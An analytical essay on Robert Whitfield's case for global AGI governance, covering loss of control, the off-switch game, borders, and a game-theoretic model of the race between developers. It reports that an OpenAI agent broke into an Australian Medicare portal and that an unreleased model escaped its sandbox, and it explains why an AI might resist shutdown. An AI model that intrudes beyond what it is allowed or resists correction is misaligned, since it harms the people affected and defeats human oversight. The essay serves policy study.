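# Robert Whitfield on AGI risk, urgency and the race between companies and states

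## Who Robert Whitfield is and what Whitfield argued before ChatGPT

Robert Whitfield is a former senior vice president of the aircraft maker Airbus who has spent about twenty years working on environmental policy and global governance. He chairs the One World Trust, a British charity, and has chaired the artificial intelligence (AI) working group of the World Federalist Movement, an international association that campaigns for a democratic world federation. In a handful of articles and papers since 2020, he has come to argue that people may lose control of AI, that no country can guard against this alone, and that governments therefore need common rules in force before that happens.

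Whitfield had a career in international business and then took a master's degree in environmental policy, according to the One World Trust's *Our People* page. He relies on others for technical matters. In *The Regulation Tortoise and the AI Hare*, a 2023 opinion article for the news agency Inter Press Service, he takes his estimates of when human-level AI might arrive from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and his example of a controllable design from Stuart Russell. His own argument is about institutions, and it can be no stronger than the technical judgements it relies on.

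The Charity Commission's official register entry, *Trustees ONE WORLD TRUST*, showed Whitfield as chair in February 2026, with an appointment date of 16 January 2014, and the Trust still listed him as Chair of Trustees in June 2026. It is unclear whether he still chairs the working group. The group named him as chair in a 2024 submission to the United Nations on behalf of the World Federalist Movement–Institute for Global Policy (WFM-IGP). It met regularly through 2025, according to WFM-IGP's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, scheduled a session by the group, *Advancing identification of large-scale and high-impact AI risks* (2026), for 7 July 2026. Neither the report's entry on the group nor the session listing names a chair.

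### Two organisations with a federalist outlook

A cross-party group of British members of parliament founded the One World Trust in 1951 out of a shared interest in world peace, global institutions and the international rule of law. Trustees and volunteers run the charity, which has no paid staff, according to its *Our Trustees* page.

The World Federalist Movement is slightly older. Its founders met in Montreux in 1947 because nuclear weapons had, for the first time, given people the means to destroy civilisation, and they concluded that relations between sovereign states were too weak a safeguard. John Vlasto, who chairs the movement, repeats this reasoning in the WFM-IGP report and extends it to climate change and AI. He argues that no nation can solve such problems alone, because they now extend beyond national borders while political authority has stayed mostly national.

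World federalists believe in subsidiarity, the principle that the lowest level of government able to deal with a problem should do so, from the family and the city upwards. They would leave to global bodies only what needs a global decision. Anyone in the movement who wants global rules for AI therefore has to show both that AI is dangerous and that national and regional rules would fail.

Federalists supported stronger world institutions seventy years before the question of AI arose. Their conclusion that AI calls for such institutions is therefore open to suspicion, since their general outlook would recommend much the same for any technology whose effects cross borders. That doesn't make the conclusion wrong, but it does mean that the case for it has to rest on facts about AI.

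The two organisations are also not independent of each other. The Trust is an associate member of the movement, and its board includes Vlasto and Asim Butt, the vice-chair of the movement's executive. When the Trust and the working group publish the same opinion, it is therefore safer to count it once.

### The terms and the argument

Most of the AI in use around 2020 did one kind of job, such as ranking posts or recognising faces. In the Inter Press Service article, Whitfield defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches human ability across a wide range of fields. Superintelligence means AI vastly more capable than humans. Whitfield expects uncontrolled progress to lead to AGI and then to superintelligence.

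Neither definition includes a test for AGI. "A wide range of fields" might mean most office work or nearly everything a person can do, so two people who accept Whitfield's wording could disagree about whether a given system is already AGI. That ambiguity is a problem for an argument about acting before AGI arrives.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Loss of control is narrower and means that people can no longer correct or switch off an AI system whose actions harm them. Either can happen without the other. A system might resist correction for a week, do a good deal of damage and then break down, and people might cause a catastrophe with an AI that does exactly as they ask. The One World Trust's programme page, *AI Governance*, allows for the second possibility by listing accidents and malevolence alongside loss of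 control as sources of existential risk. Whitfield's signed articles base the case for existential risk on loss of control.

The whole argument has four steps:

1. Advanced AI could escape human control, and people might never get that control back.
2. National borders do not contain AI, so one country's rules cannot protect even its own citizens.
3. Competition between companies and between states speeds development up.
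4. Effective global governance therefore has to be in place before AGI arrives.

The last step, that action must come before the harm, depends on the first, that lost control could never be recovered. Legislators usually regulate a product after it has injured people. In the 2023 article, Whitfield objects that this habit is regrettable with ordinary harms but could be fatal with an existential one, because nobody would be left in a position to respond. If control could be recovered after a failure, the case for acting in advance would be only the ordinary case for prudence.

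The second step is the reason the rules have to be global, and the third is the reason they are urgent. Someone who accepted the first two steps and doubted the third would still want a treaty, but would see no need to negotiate it faster than usual.

The third step also needs the most careful attribution. The 2023 article describes a contest between AI, the hare, and regulation, the tortoise. The explicit statement that technology companies are racing one another, and that leading AI states are too, comes from *AI Global Governance*, an unsigned project page of the One World Trust. The page reports the outcome of the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024, so the Trust must have written it after the summit.

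### Who wrote what

The public record is thin. Whitfield signed two articles. *Engaging with AI Global Governance* appeared on the movement's website in 2021, after 21 April, and the Inter Press Service published the other on 16 June 2023. In *The Narrow Path* (Wood, 2024), a post of 12 November 2024, the blogger David Wood gathered questions and answers from a webinar in which Whitfield was one of five panellists.

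The longest early work, *Effective, Timely and Global* (November 2020), is collective. WFM-IGP credits the report to the working group on its website, while the Trust describes it as a joint production of the group and the Trust. No single author takes credit for it, so it shows what Whitfield was willing to publish under his group's name, which is weaker evidence of his own views than a signed opinion. The same applies to the group's 2024 submission to the UN.

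The working group credits the 2021 paper *AI Global Governance – What are we aiming for?* to its chair, Whitfield, on its WFM-IGP page, *Transnational Working Group on the Global Governance of AI*, but the Trust calls the paper its own report. It was probably written by Whitfield and issued by the Trust.

The remaining texts belong to the One World Trust and have no named author. They include the project pages and three blog posts, and the Trust attributes its blog only to "Trustees and associates". *AI Governance*, subtitled "Quo Vadis?", dates from November 2020, and the other two posts date from 2023. One of these is about AI safety and the UN Security Council, and the Trust mentions it in its account of its *AI Safety* project. The other, *Beyond the Paradox*, responds to proposals by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer, and the Trust presents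 it as its own view. As chair, Whitfield may have drafted any of these texts, but they are evidence of the Trust's views and only indirectly of his.

### The position in 2020 and 2021

In *Engaging with AI Global Governance*, Whitfield describes how the 2020 report came about. The movement set up the working group in 2019, and its members first disagreed about its name and whether it should deal with AI alone or with digital, emerging or "disruptive" technologies in general. They chose a long title that covered both views and agreed to start with AI. They then mapped the organisations and issues in the field and drafted a statement of what they wanted from global governance. They noticed only afterwards that the statement had "no argumentation, and no evidence to support its assertions and aspirations", so they wrote the report to supply both.

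So the group settled its aims before it wrote down its reasons. Campaigning bodies often do this, and a reason found late may still be sound, but the order is consistent with the suspicion that the group's commitment to federalism came before its concern about AI.

The report covered the opportunities and threats of AI and the governance that the group thought they called for, with policy recommendations and a proposed roadmap. The group sent it to a wide circle of experts. The paper that followed in 2021 was about what a good system of global governance would look like and which existing international processes might lead to one. According to the Trust, this paper broadened the path somewhat so that minor differences would not keep possible allies apart. In a companion study, described on the Trust's page *The Pressing Need for Effective, Timely and Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*,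 Patrick Sharkey examined whether a model of AI regulation that Matthew Scherer had designed for national law and courts could work internationally. Judging by these descriptions, much of the early effort went into designing institutions.

Whitfield's 2021 article and the Trust's "Quo Vadis?" post summarize the position from these years. Both refer to the 2020 report for the full case, and a theme they omit may well appear in that report or in the 2021 paper.

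Whitfield's 2021 article already included existential risk among the pitfalls of AI. The list starts with the manipulative algorithms of social media, followed by lethal autonomous robots, the effects on work and society, and the possible deskilling of human beings. It ends with "the existential risk of loss of control to a superintelligence", the article's only mention of superintelligence. Whitfield does not explain how such a loss of control might happen, and the article does not mention AGI.

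Whitfield's list moves from "today" to "tomorrow" and onwards, so its order may reflect distance in time more than importance, and a writer can also keep the gravest item for the end. The "Quo Vadis?" post has a similar arrangement. It opens with the benefits, including an era of abundance, and then looks "a bit further into the future" to an ever more intelligent AI that could define the future of humanity. It places the danger further off and doesn't explain how it would come about. The Trust's *Pressing Need* page seems to date from before March 2023, because it describes a submission that the Trust made that month as still to come. The page goes no further than robots making life-or-death decisions in war, and its other examples are fake news and the use of social media to influence elections.

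Before ChatGPT, Whitfield was already as firm about the need for global rules as he would ever be. In 2021 he acknowledged that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, UNESCO, the G7, the Council of Europe and the engineers' association IEEE had all taken steps, and that on 21 April the European Commission had proposed its AI Act, which he called the first legal framework for AI anywhere. He thought these efforts were not enough because none was both comprehensive and global, and AI crosses national boundaries.

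He gives that last point a single sentence, and it needed more. The "Quo Vadis?" post gives a slightly different reason, that every country will feel the impact of AI. But cars have affected every country too, and governments regulate them mostly at home. A global effect calls for global rules only if one country's failure to regulate defeats the efforts of the others. The post also cites polls at the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, a conference where a "relatively expert audience" favoured global governance. The Trust gives no figures, and people who attend a conference on governing AI are hardly representative of experts in general. The post also notes that China was absent, and concedes that no meaningful global system could do without China.

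In 2021, Whitfield's model for governing AI was climate policy. States had built what he calls a regime complex, a cluster of overlapping agreements and institutions, around the UN's climate convention. He expected people to come to see AI as a challenge of comparable size, and he asked where the equivalent regime complex for AI was. The comparison suggests he had a slow pace in mind, since governments adopted the climate convention in 1992 and were still negotiating under it when he wrote.

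The title of the 2020 report nevertheless expressed urgency, and both short texts called for global governance in the same or nearly the same words, "the sooner the better". According to the "Quo Vadis?" post, a Council of Europe committee was to meet between 15 and 17 December 2020 to decide how to proceed, and the European Union expected to have draft legislation ready in the first quarter of 2021. The Trust worried that regional organisations, which it likened to settlers in a land rush, would make their decisions without a global system in mind. Neither the post nor Whitfield's article forecast when AGI might arrive or gave a year by which global rules should be in force.

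## Why AGI could escape control and why national rules would not contain it

In 2021 Whitfield named loss of control to a superintelligence as a danger but did not explain how it might happen. He gave his reasons in two short pieces in the summer of 2023: an Inter Press Service article of 16 June, and a post about AI safety and the UN Security Council, written for the One World Trust's blog shortly before the Council discussed AI on 18 July. The Trust describes the post as its own on a project page, but it carries Whitfield's byline, so it counts as a third signed article.

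Neither piece sets the reasoning out formally. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. AI is becoming more capable very quickly.
2. If nobody controls this progress, it will lead to AGI and then to superintelligence.
3. Humanity will then lose its place as the most intelligent species on the planet, and will decline and probably die out.
4. Nobody yet has a reliable way of controlling such an AI.
5. Humanity must not knowingly run a risk of extinction.

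Whitfield concludes that controls must be in place before anyone develops advanced AI.

The step in the argument that needs the most support is the one from humans no longer being the most intelligent species to human extinction. A more intelligent AI need not harm anyone unless its aims conflict with human interests and it has the means to pursue them, which the June article doesn't discuss. In July Whitfield adds that the danger comes from an advanced intelligence whose goals are not aligned with human interests, and that it might outcompete people and deprive them of agency, perhaps permanently. He also quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and eventually take control.

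That prediction still lacks a mechanism. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual one, which it credits to the researcher Steve Omohundro. An AI with almost any objective has a reason to stop people switching it off, even if nobody programmed it to survive, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Russell's example is an AI told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off. This explains why a capable AI might resist correction, but not whether it would succeed.

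Taken literally, the moral principle that humanity must not knowingly risk extinction would forbid any project with the slightest chance of ending humanity, whatever the benefits, and Whitfield accepts that a powerful AI could do much good. His comparison with medicine suggests a more workable standard. Regulators accept some risk from a new drug, but only after long and costly trials. Whitfield thinks it makes no sense that a company can launch an immensely powerful language model without notice. Under the drug standard, he doesn't need to know how likely extinction is, because the developer has to show that the risk is acceptably low. It is harder to say what trial could show that for an AI more intelligent than the people testing it.

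### Whose judgement is it?

Whitfield offers no technical argument of his own and no probability, and relies on the experts he cites. But Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that researchers still dispute whether AI could outgrow human control, and that many of the field's bold claims lack support. They drew their sample from two academic databases, so they probably missed a good deal of technical work circulated as preprints. Even so, Whitfield can't present loss of control as settled science.

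Some critics distrust the people giving the warnings. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *AI's existential crisis*, note that AI companies now warn of the existential risks of their own technology, and argue that the public should demand more from them than promises of economic growth. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues more harshly that AI companies flood the debate with possible future dangers, much as tobacco companies in the 1950s responded to unwelcome findings by calling for more research.

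One answer is that many of the warnings come from outside the AI industry. Whitfield cites a May 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and describes it as a letter from 350 leading AI executives and researchers. Two of the signatories, Brauner and Chan (2023), wrote in *TIME* that most of those who signed were academics who did not work for the industry. A danger can also be real whatever a company's motive for talking about it. Whitfield himself calls for binding rules, which an industry trying to avoid regulation would hardly want, and he wanted academics and civil society at the Bletchley summit as a counterweight to the big technology companies. Both pieces also mention deepfakes and other current harms, so he does not use distant dangers to push present ones aside.

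Whitfield names three ways these dangers could arise, in a single sentence: human error, bad actors and rogue states. The difference matters for policy. Standards and inspections can reduce mistakes by a developer who wants to be careful, but a criminal group or a hostile government would ignore them. Rules meant to stop such groups have to restrict something they need, such as advanced chips or access to trained models.

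### Russell's AI that lets people switch it off

As a remedy, Whitfield cites what Russell calls Beneficial AI. The AI's goal is to carry out human preferences, but it has no complete list of them and has to work them out by observing people. Since it may have misread them, it has a reason to let people switch it off.

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues turned this idea into a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action but does not know how much it would help or harm the human. The robot can act at once without human oversight, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Being switched off has a value of zero.

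Suppose, for example, that the AI believes an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to the human. Acting at once yields −5 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the AI waits, a human who judges well will allow the action if it is worth +10 and stop it if it is worth −20, so waiting yields +5 on average. The AI does best by leaving the decision to the human, because the human's choice contains information that the AI lacks.

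The paper expresses the incentive to wait as Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}. Here U is the value of the action, E is the average over the AI's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. In the example, Δ is 5 − 0 = 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative when the human judges perfectly, and that it is positive whenever the AI thinks the action might be either good or bad.

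The result depends on the human's judgement. The table adds a human who decides by tossing a coin, and a second action that the AI expects to do good on average.

| What the AI does | Action worth +10 or −20 | Action worth +20 or −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | −5 | +5 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Lets a good judge decide | +5 | +10 |
| Lets a coin toss decide | −2.5 | +2.5 |

If the human judges badly, the AI switches itself off when it expects harm, which is safe, but does best by overriding the human when it expects good. With these numbers, the AI prefers to wait only if the human is right more than two-thirds of the time.

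This is a problem for an argument about superintelligence. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, and a superintelligence might judge adults to be little better qualified to use one. Uncertainty about what people want could still make it defer, because people know things about this that the AI does not.

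Suppose instead that an AI is certain an action is worth +10 when its true value is −20. It expects to learn nothing from the human, and if it thinks the human chooses wrongly one time in ten, it values waiting at 9 and acting at 10. So it acts, and causes the harm that the off switch was meant to prevent.

Whitfield calls such a system very challenging to build and says it was doubtful even before GPT-4 that one would be ready in time. He wants to combine it with a system of governance and practical measures, such as limits on the computing power available to a language model. A safe design does not constrain developers who don't use it, and they may be in another country.

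### Borders and the weakest link

Whitfield argues only briefly for global rules. In June 2023 he wrote that AI systems can act across borders, as cloud services do, and that making them work together would be a key challenge. In July he added that the threat is globally significant and that people already have wide access to the technology. The need for systems to work together calls for common technical standards, which industry bodies often write without a treaty. The ability to act across borders is a better reason, but, as with cars, it calls for global rules only if one country's failure defeats everyone else's efforts.

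Suleyman and Bremmer (2023) made that missing claim in August, in *The AI power paradox*. They argued that AI safety depends on the worst-governed country, company or technology, since one "breakout" model could do untold damage, whereas progress on climate change depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. They pointed out that AI is easy to copy. Meta's Llama-1 leaked onto the internet within days of its debut, and three years after GPT-3, open-source teams had matched its performance with models less than one-sixtieth its size. They proposed governing AI in every country and across the whole supply chain, from chips to users.

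In its unsigned post *Beyond the Paradox*, the One World Trust endorsed this requirement, which Suleyman and Bremmer call impermeability, as "absolutely essential" for advanced intelligence, but noted that they had not made clear how to achieve it. The Trust wanted an overarching convention, modelled on the UN conventions on the law of the sea or climate change, along with better enforcement and more use of existing UN agencies. It thought governments should take account of Russia and of outliers such as North Korea. It also suggested exploring a world federal government, but admitted this was a distant prospect.

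Whitfield used climate policy as his model in 2021 and proposed a UN framework convention on AI in June 2023. Suleyman and Bremmer's contrast between climate and AI counts against that model. A climate treaty can do some good even if several large emitters stay outside it. But if AI safety really depends on the worst-governed country, a convention has a serious gap if that country is free to ignore it.

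Suleyman and Bremmer overstate their case, though, when they say there is little use in regulating AI in some countries and not in others. If ten developers each had a one per cent chance of releasing a catastrophic AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be nearly ten per cent. Laws that made nine of them safe would cut it to one per cent, removing most of the danger. The gain would shrink if developers moved to wherever the rules were loosest, and Whitfield would say that a one per cent risk of extinction is still far too high.

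### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

An incident in 2026 illustrates this argument. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases this timeline on government emails and texts. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or kept lasting access.

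OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past runs. It told the Australians on 10 September by emailing an address for public tip-offs, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he described its direct effects as minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

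This supports Whitfield's point that AI can act across borders. An agent from OpenAI, an American company, got into an Australian government server, and the Australian authorities didn't know for almost three months. It was not loss of control in the full sense, since nothing in the published timeline suggests that the agent resisted correction. But OpenAI didn't notice what the agent had done until much later, which is alarming for a different reason.

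The breach fits the picture of the weakest jurisdiction less well. The agent came from one of the best-known AI companies in the world, based in the United States, which has the capacity to regulate AI. An American law on the testing of unreleased models could have applied to it. The Australians could also have partly protected themselves, since the agent exploited a flaw in a server that they ran. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, reported that the breach had exposed gaps in Australia's cyber defences.

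In September Albanese stressed the need for global safeguards, and in November his government announced a national AI safety regulator. Its standards would bind every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia and require them to report incidents quickly, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). It was unclear whether the breach had broken any existing Australian law. The government is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Such a law would give Australia leverage over companies that want Australian customers, but much less over developers that don't. Penalties would also come after the damage, which is the order Whitfield objects to.

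### Would a few governments be enough?

If only a handful of companies can build the most dangerous systems, the governments that host them may be able to control those systems without the rest of the world. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* identifies three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as the largest sources of AI innovation. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Global AI governance* that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States may be enough to deal with the key risks, because few governments have the capacity to develop and regulate AI.

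This seems to me the most serious problem with Whitfield's insistence on the UN. He can reply that an agreement among three powers is already international governance, so even if the objection holds, purely national rules fall short. He can also say that the concentration won't last, given how fast developers copy and shrink each other's models. His other reason for preferring the UN, that a small group such as the G7 would lack legitimacy, is about fairness more than safety, since a treaty among three powers could be unfair to everyone else and still prevent a catastrophe.

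The EU can regulate American and Chinese AI companies without a global treaty. Suleyman and Bremmer complained in 2023 that its AI Act would apply in full only from 2026, when models would have advanced beyond recognition. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Roberts and colleagues had already noted that companies often follow European rules elsewhere too. But keeping a model out of the European market doesn't stop anyone training it in California or Shenzhen, and it wouldn't protect against an AI that had already escaped its developer.

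Roberts and colleagues also doubt that a powerful new global body is feasible, because states see AI as a source of advantage over one another and disagree about which risks to address first. An AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, one of the ideas Whitfield mentions, would lack the physical bottlenecks that help inspectors control nuclear material. The agency was founded in 1957 but gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, even though governments broadly agreed that nuclear weapons threatened human existence. No such agreement exists about AI. Roberts and colleagues would therefore rather strengthen existing institutions and coordinate them better, and treat new bodies as a secondary priority.

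Like Roberts and colleagues, the Trust wants to use existing bodies and make them work together, but the two disagree over whether that can be enough. Roberts and colleagues show that a comprehensive regime would be hard to create, but that difficulty doesn't make a weaker one adequate. They concede that participants in a loose arrangement can shirk or break their promises, and report that fewer than a quarter of the states behind UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics had worked with UNESCO to put its policy tools into practice. Slow and patchy progress on a problem such as biased software still helps the people it reaches, but with an AI that nobody can switch off, it would help only if the few states able to build one kept their promises.

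## The race between companies and between states

Whitfield bases his case for urgency on a race, but he and the Trust use the word for three different contests, each of which would need a different remedy.

The competitors in the 2020 post "Quo Vadis?" are international bodies that want to lead AI governance. The One World Trust pictures them as covered wagons lined up for the Oklahoma land rush of 1889, with the Council of Europe, the European Union and UNESCO in front. At the Athens Roundtable, their representatives stressed how closely they worked together, then each pitched their own organisation's approach. If this is the race, the competitors need to agree on a common goal. In July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press, China and 28 other countries founded another such body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The United Nations had planned its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance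 for the same summer.

In June 2023 Whitfield compared AI to Aesop's hare and regulation to the tortoise. The hare loses because it takes a nap, and Whitfield warned against assuming that AI will stop in the same way. His remedy was faster regulation. That autumn the Trust described a similar race in *Beyond the Paradox*, writing that the private sector was ahead of governments in AI.

The One World Trust's unsigned project page describes a race among AI developers, both companies and states. Looking back on 2024, the Trust calls it the "worst possible environment for developing high risk products". Faster regulators would help, but the competitors would also have to slow down. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) also distinguishes a race between a handful of companies from one between two superpowers, and finds neither meaningfully regulated.

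### Why companies have the upper hand

In signed articles from 2023, Whitfield explains why companies matter so much. Universities had played an important part in developing AI, but the big technology companies had far more computing power and staff. They came to dominate the field and, in his view, the public debate about it.

Companies could also release what they liked. Whitfield observes that a new plastic toy duck has to meet numerous safety standards, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached the public with no official regulatory control. His comparison with medicines fits AI better, because drug trials are meant to find unknown hazards, whereas toy standards mostly deal with known ones, such as small parts.

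In July 2023 Whitfield put spending on AI safety at less than 1% of research and development, while Hinton recommended 50%. Whitfield gives no source for the lower figure and doesn't define safety spending, which is hard to separate from other research spending. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, may make it both safer and easier to sell. Still, a company might hesitate to make such a large change alone, because moving from 1% to 50% on a fixed budget would cut its other research roughly in half while its rivals continued theirs.

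Regulation could strengthen the largest companies further. The One World Trust agreed with Suleyman and Bremmer that developers should have to prove their AI safe, even if this raised barriers to entry that favoured Big Tech. It also worried that companies would use their influence to shape the rules.

OpenAI's leaders say in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but the last point is serious. A company with a monopoly on AGI would have less reason to hurry, but nobody else would be able to restrain it.

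### Negotiating with China and Russia

Among states, Whitfield described different priorities in 2023 more than an outright race. The United States strongly supported innovation, Europe put more effort into safety and regulation, and Britain sought a middle way closer to the American approach.

Whitfield still wanted China and Russia in the negotiations. China has one of the world's two strongest AI sectors, so an agreement without it would leave out much of what needs governing. Some people object that constructive engagement with authoritarian governments validates their record on human rights and democracy. Whitfield accepted that the differences were major but thought AI was too serious to let them prevent effective governance. In July he added that there were some shared views to build on, without naming them, and that problems with the two countries were no excuse for not exploring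 "what can be agreed now".

This is a good argument for talking, but an agreement also has to hold when each side suspects the other of cheating. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, judged in 2026 that competition between the United States and China had stalled discussions on global AI governance, and that enforceable agreements were politically untenable for both at present. Smaller steps have proved possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), welcomed moves by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

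### A simple model of the race

Whitfield gives no formal model of the race, so the one below is only an illustration with invented numbers. Two developers, A and B, which might be companies or states, each choose to be careful or to rush. Each cell gives A's payoff first and then B's.

| A's choice | B's choice | No shared danger | Shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
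| Rushes | Careful | 4, 1 | 2, −1 |
| Careful | Rushes | 1, 4 | −1, 2 |
| Rushes | Rushes | 2, 2 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Without a shared danger, the race is what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does. If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful, and if B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. The same holds for B, so both rush and get 2, although both would have got 3 if they had been careful.

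Suppose rushing might cause a catastrophe that hurts both sides. The last column subtracts an expected loss of 2 from each side's payoff if one side rushes, and 2.5 if both do. A careful developer facing a careful rival no longer gains by rushing, because it would get 2 instead of 3. But if the rival rushes, the developer still does better by rushing too, getting −0.5 instead of −1. The situation is therefore stable when both sides are careful and when both rush, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

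If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, being careful is worth 4p − 1 to A on average and rushing is worth 2.5p − 0.5. Being careful is therefore the better choice when p is more than one-third. Inspections could raise p above one-third by giving each side reason to trust the other, even if neither cares about the other's welfare.

Verification alone fails if one side, B, doesn't believe in the danger. B then acts on the middle column of payoffs and rushes whatever A does, so A does better to rush as well. B would rush openly, so inspectors would have nothing hidden to find. A penalty of more than 1 for rushing would work, because B would then do better by taking care, even if it still didn't believe in the danger. This is a reason to want binding rules as well as inspections.

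Mutual rushing is stable in this example because the second developer to rush adds only 0.5 to the expected loss but gains 1 by not falling behind. If rushing added more than 1 to the expected loss, the second developer would do better to hold back, even against a reckless rival. This is awkward for the argument that safety depends on the weakest link, because if one reckless developer is enough to ruin everyone, a second adds little to the danger and has less reason to hold back.

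Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reasons much like a player who expects everyone else to rush, although the loss he faces is his career, not extinction. According to Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Liu expects AI to match his specialist programming within a year. He sees no point in slacking off or obstructing the work, since other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he feels he has no choice but to join the "cruel arms race".

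Talk of a race can make matters worse. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* objects that AI may have no finish line and that the race metaphor amplifies fears of being left behind. In the model, such fears lower p. If coming first brought no lasting advantage, the rusher's payoff of 4 would also be too high. If that payoff were below 3, a developer would have no reason to rush ahead of a careful rival, even if there were no danger.

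### What happened in 2026

One clue to how much time a careful developer has is the lag between the best closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag from the day a public closed model first reached the open model's score. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, with no better open model available, the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

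Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and put the gap at roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that public scores overstate how well open models perform. Raschka notes that companies also keep stronger models to themselves. But by any of these figures, a leading company that stopped alone would lose its advantage over freely available models within a year if the developers of those models kept up their pace.

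In August 2026, despite the race, OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the company had early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its own safety framework. That same week, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the real danger was the concentration of AI in a few companies, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026).

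OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models again in September, this time until 1 October. Competition therefore doesn't make restraint impossible, but both pauses were short and came only after something had gone wrong. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI was arguing for shared rules when it made this claim, but the claim is plausible. By Raschka's measure, Anthropic had the best public model in early December, so OpenAI had no lead over its closest rival to give up.

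Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement looked difficult. On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

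They suggested perplexity as the measure, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better predictions lower the number. Researchers also use its logarithm, called loss. Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published his company's loss figures and offered to collaborate. He objected that loss doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that loss doesn't measure. A company could then respect the limit and still build a much more dangerous AI.

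This was a real exchange of information between rivals, and Kaplan points out that companies rarely share such data. But competition also hinders the verification that might restrain it. Anthropic gave the evaluator METR access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

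Competition law also makes it harder for companies to slow down together. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Whether or not the suit has merit, companies that coordinate their pace without government approval run a legal risk, which lends some support to Whitfield's demand for public rules.

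Amodei had called for slower progress that month. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned of a commercial "race to the bottom", which he hoped to replace with a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed about the commercial pressure but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially on the advice of the company that was winning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and so draws its rivals into both races. Amodei's second essay partly meets Karpf's objection by proposing laws on testing, outside evaluators and the pace of development. He still considers a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

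### Democracies, two superpowers or everyone

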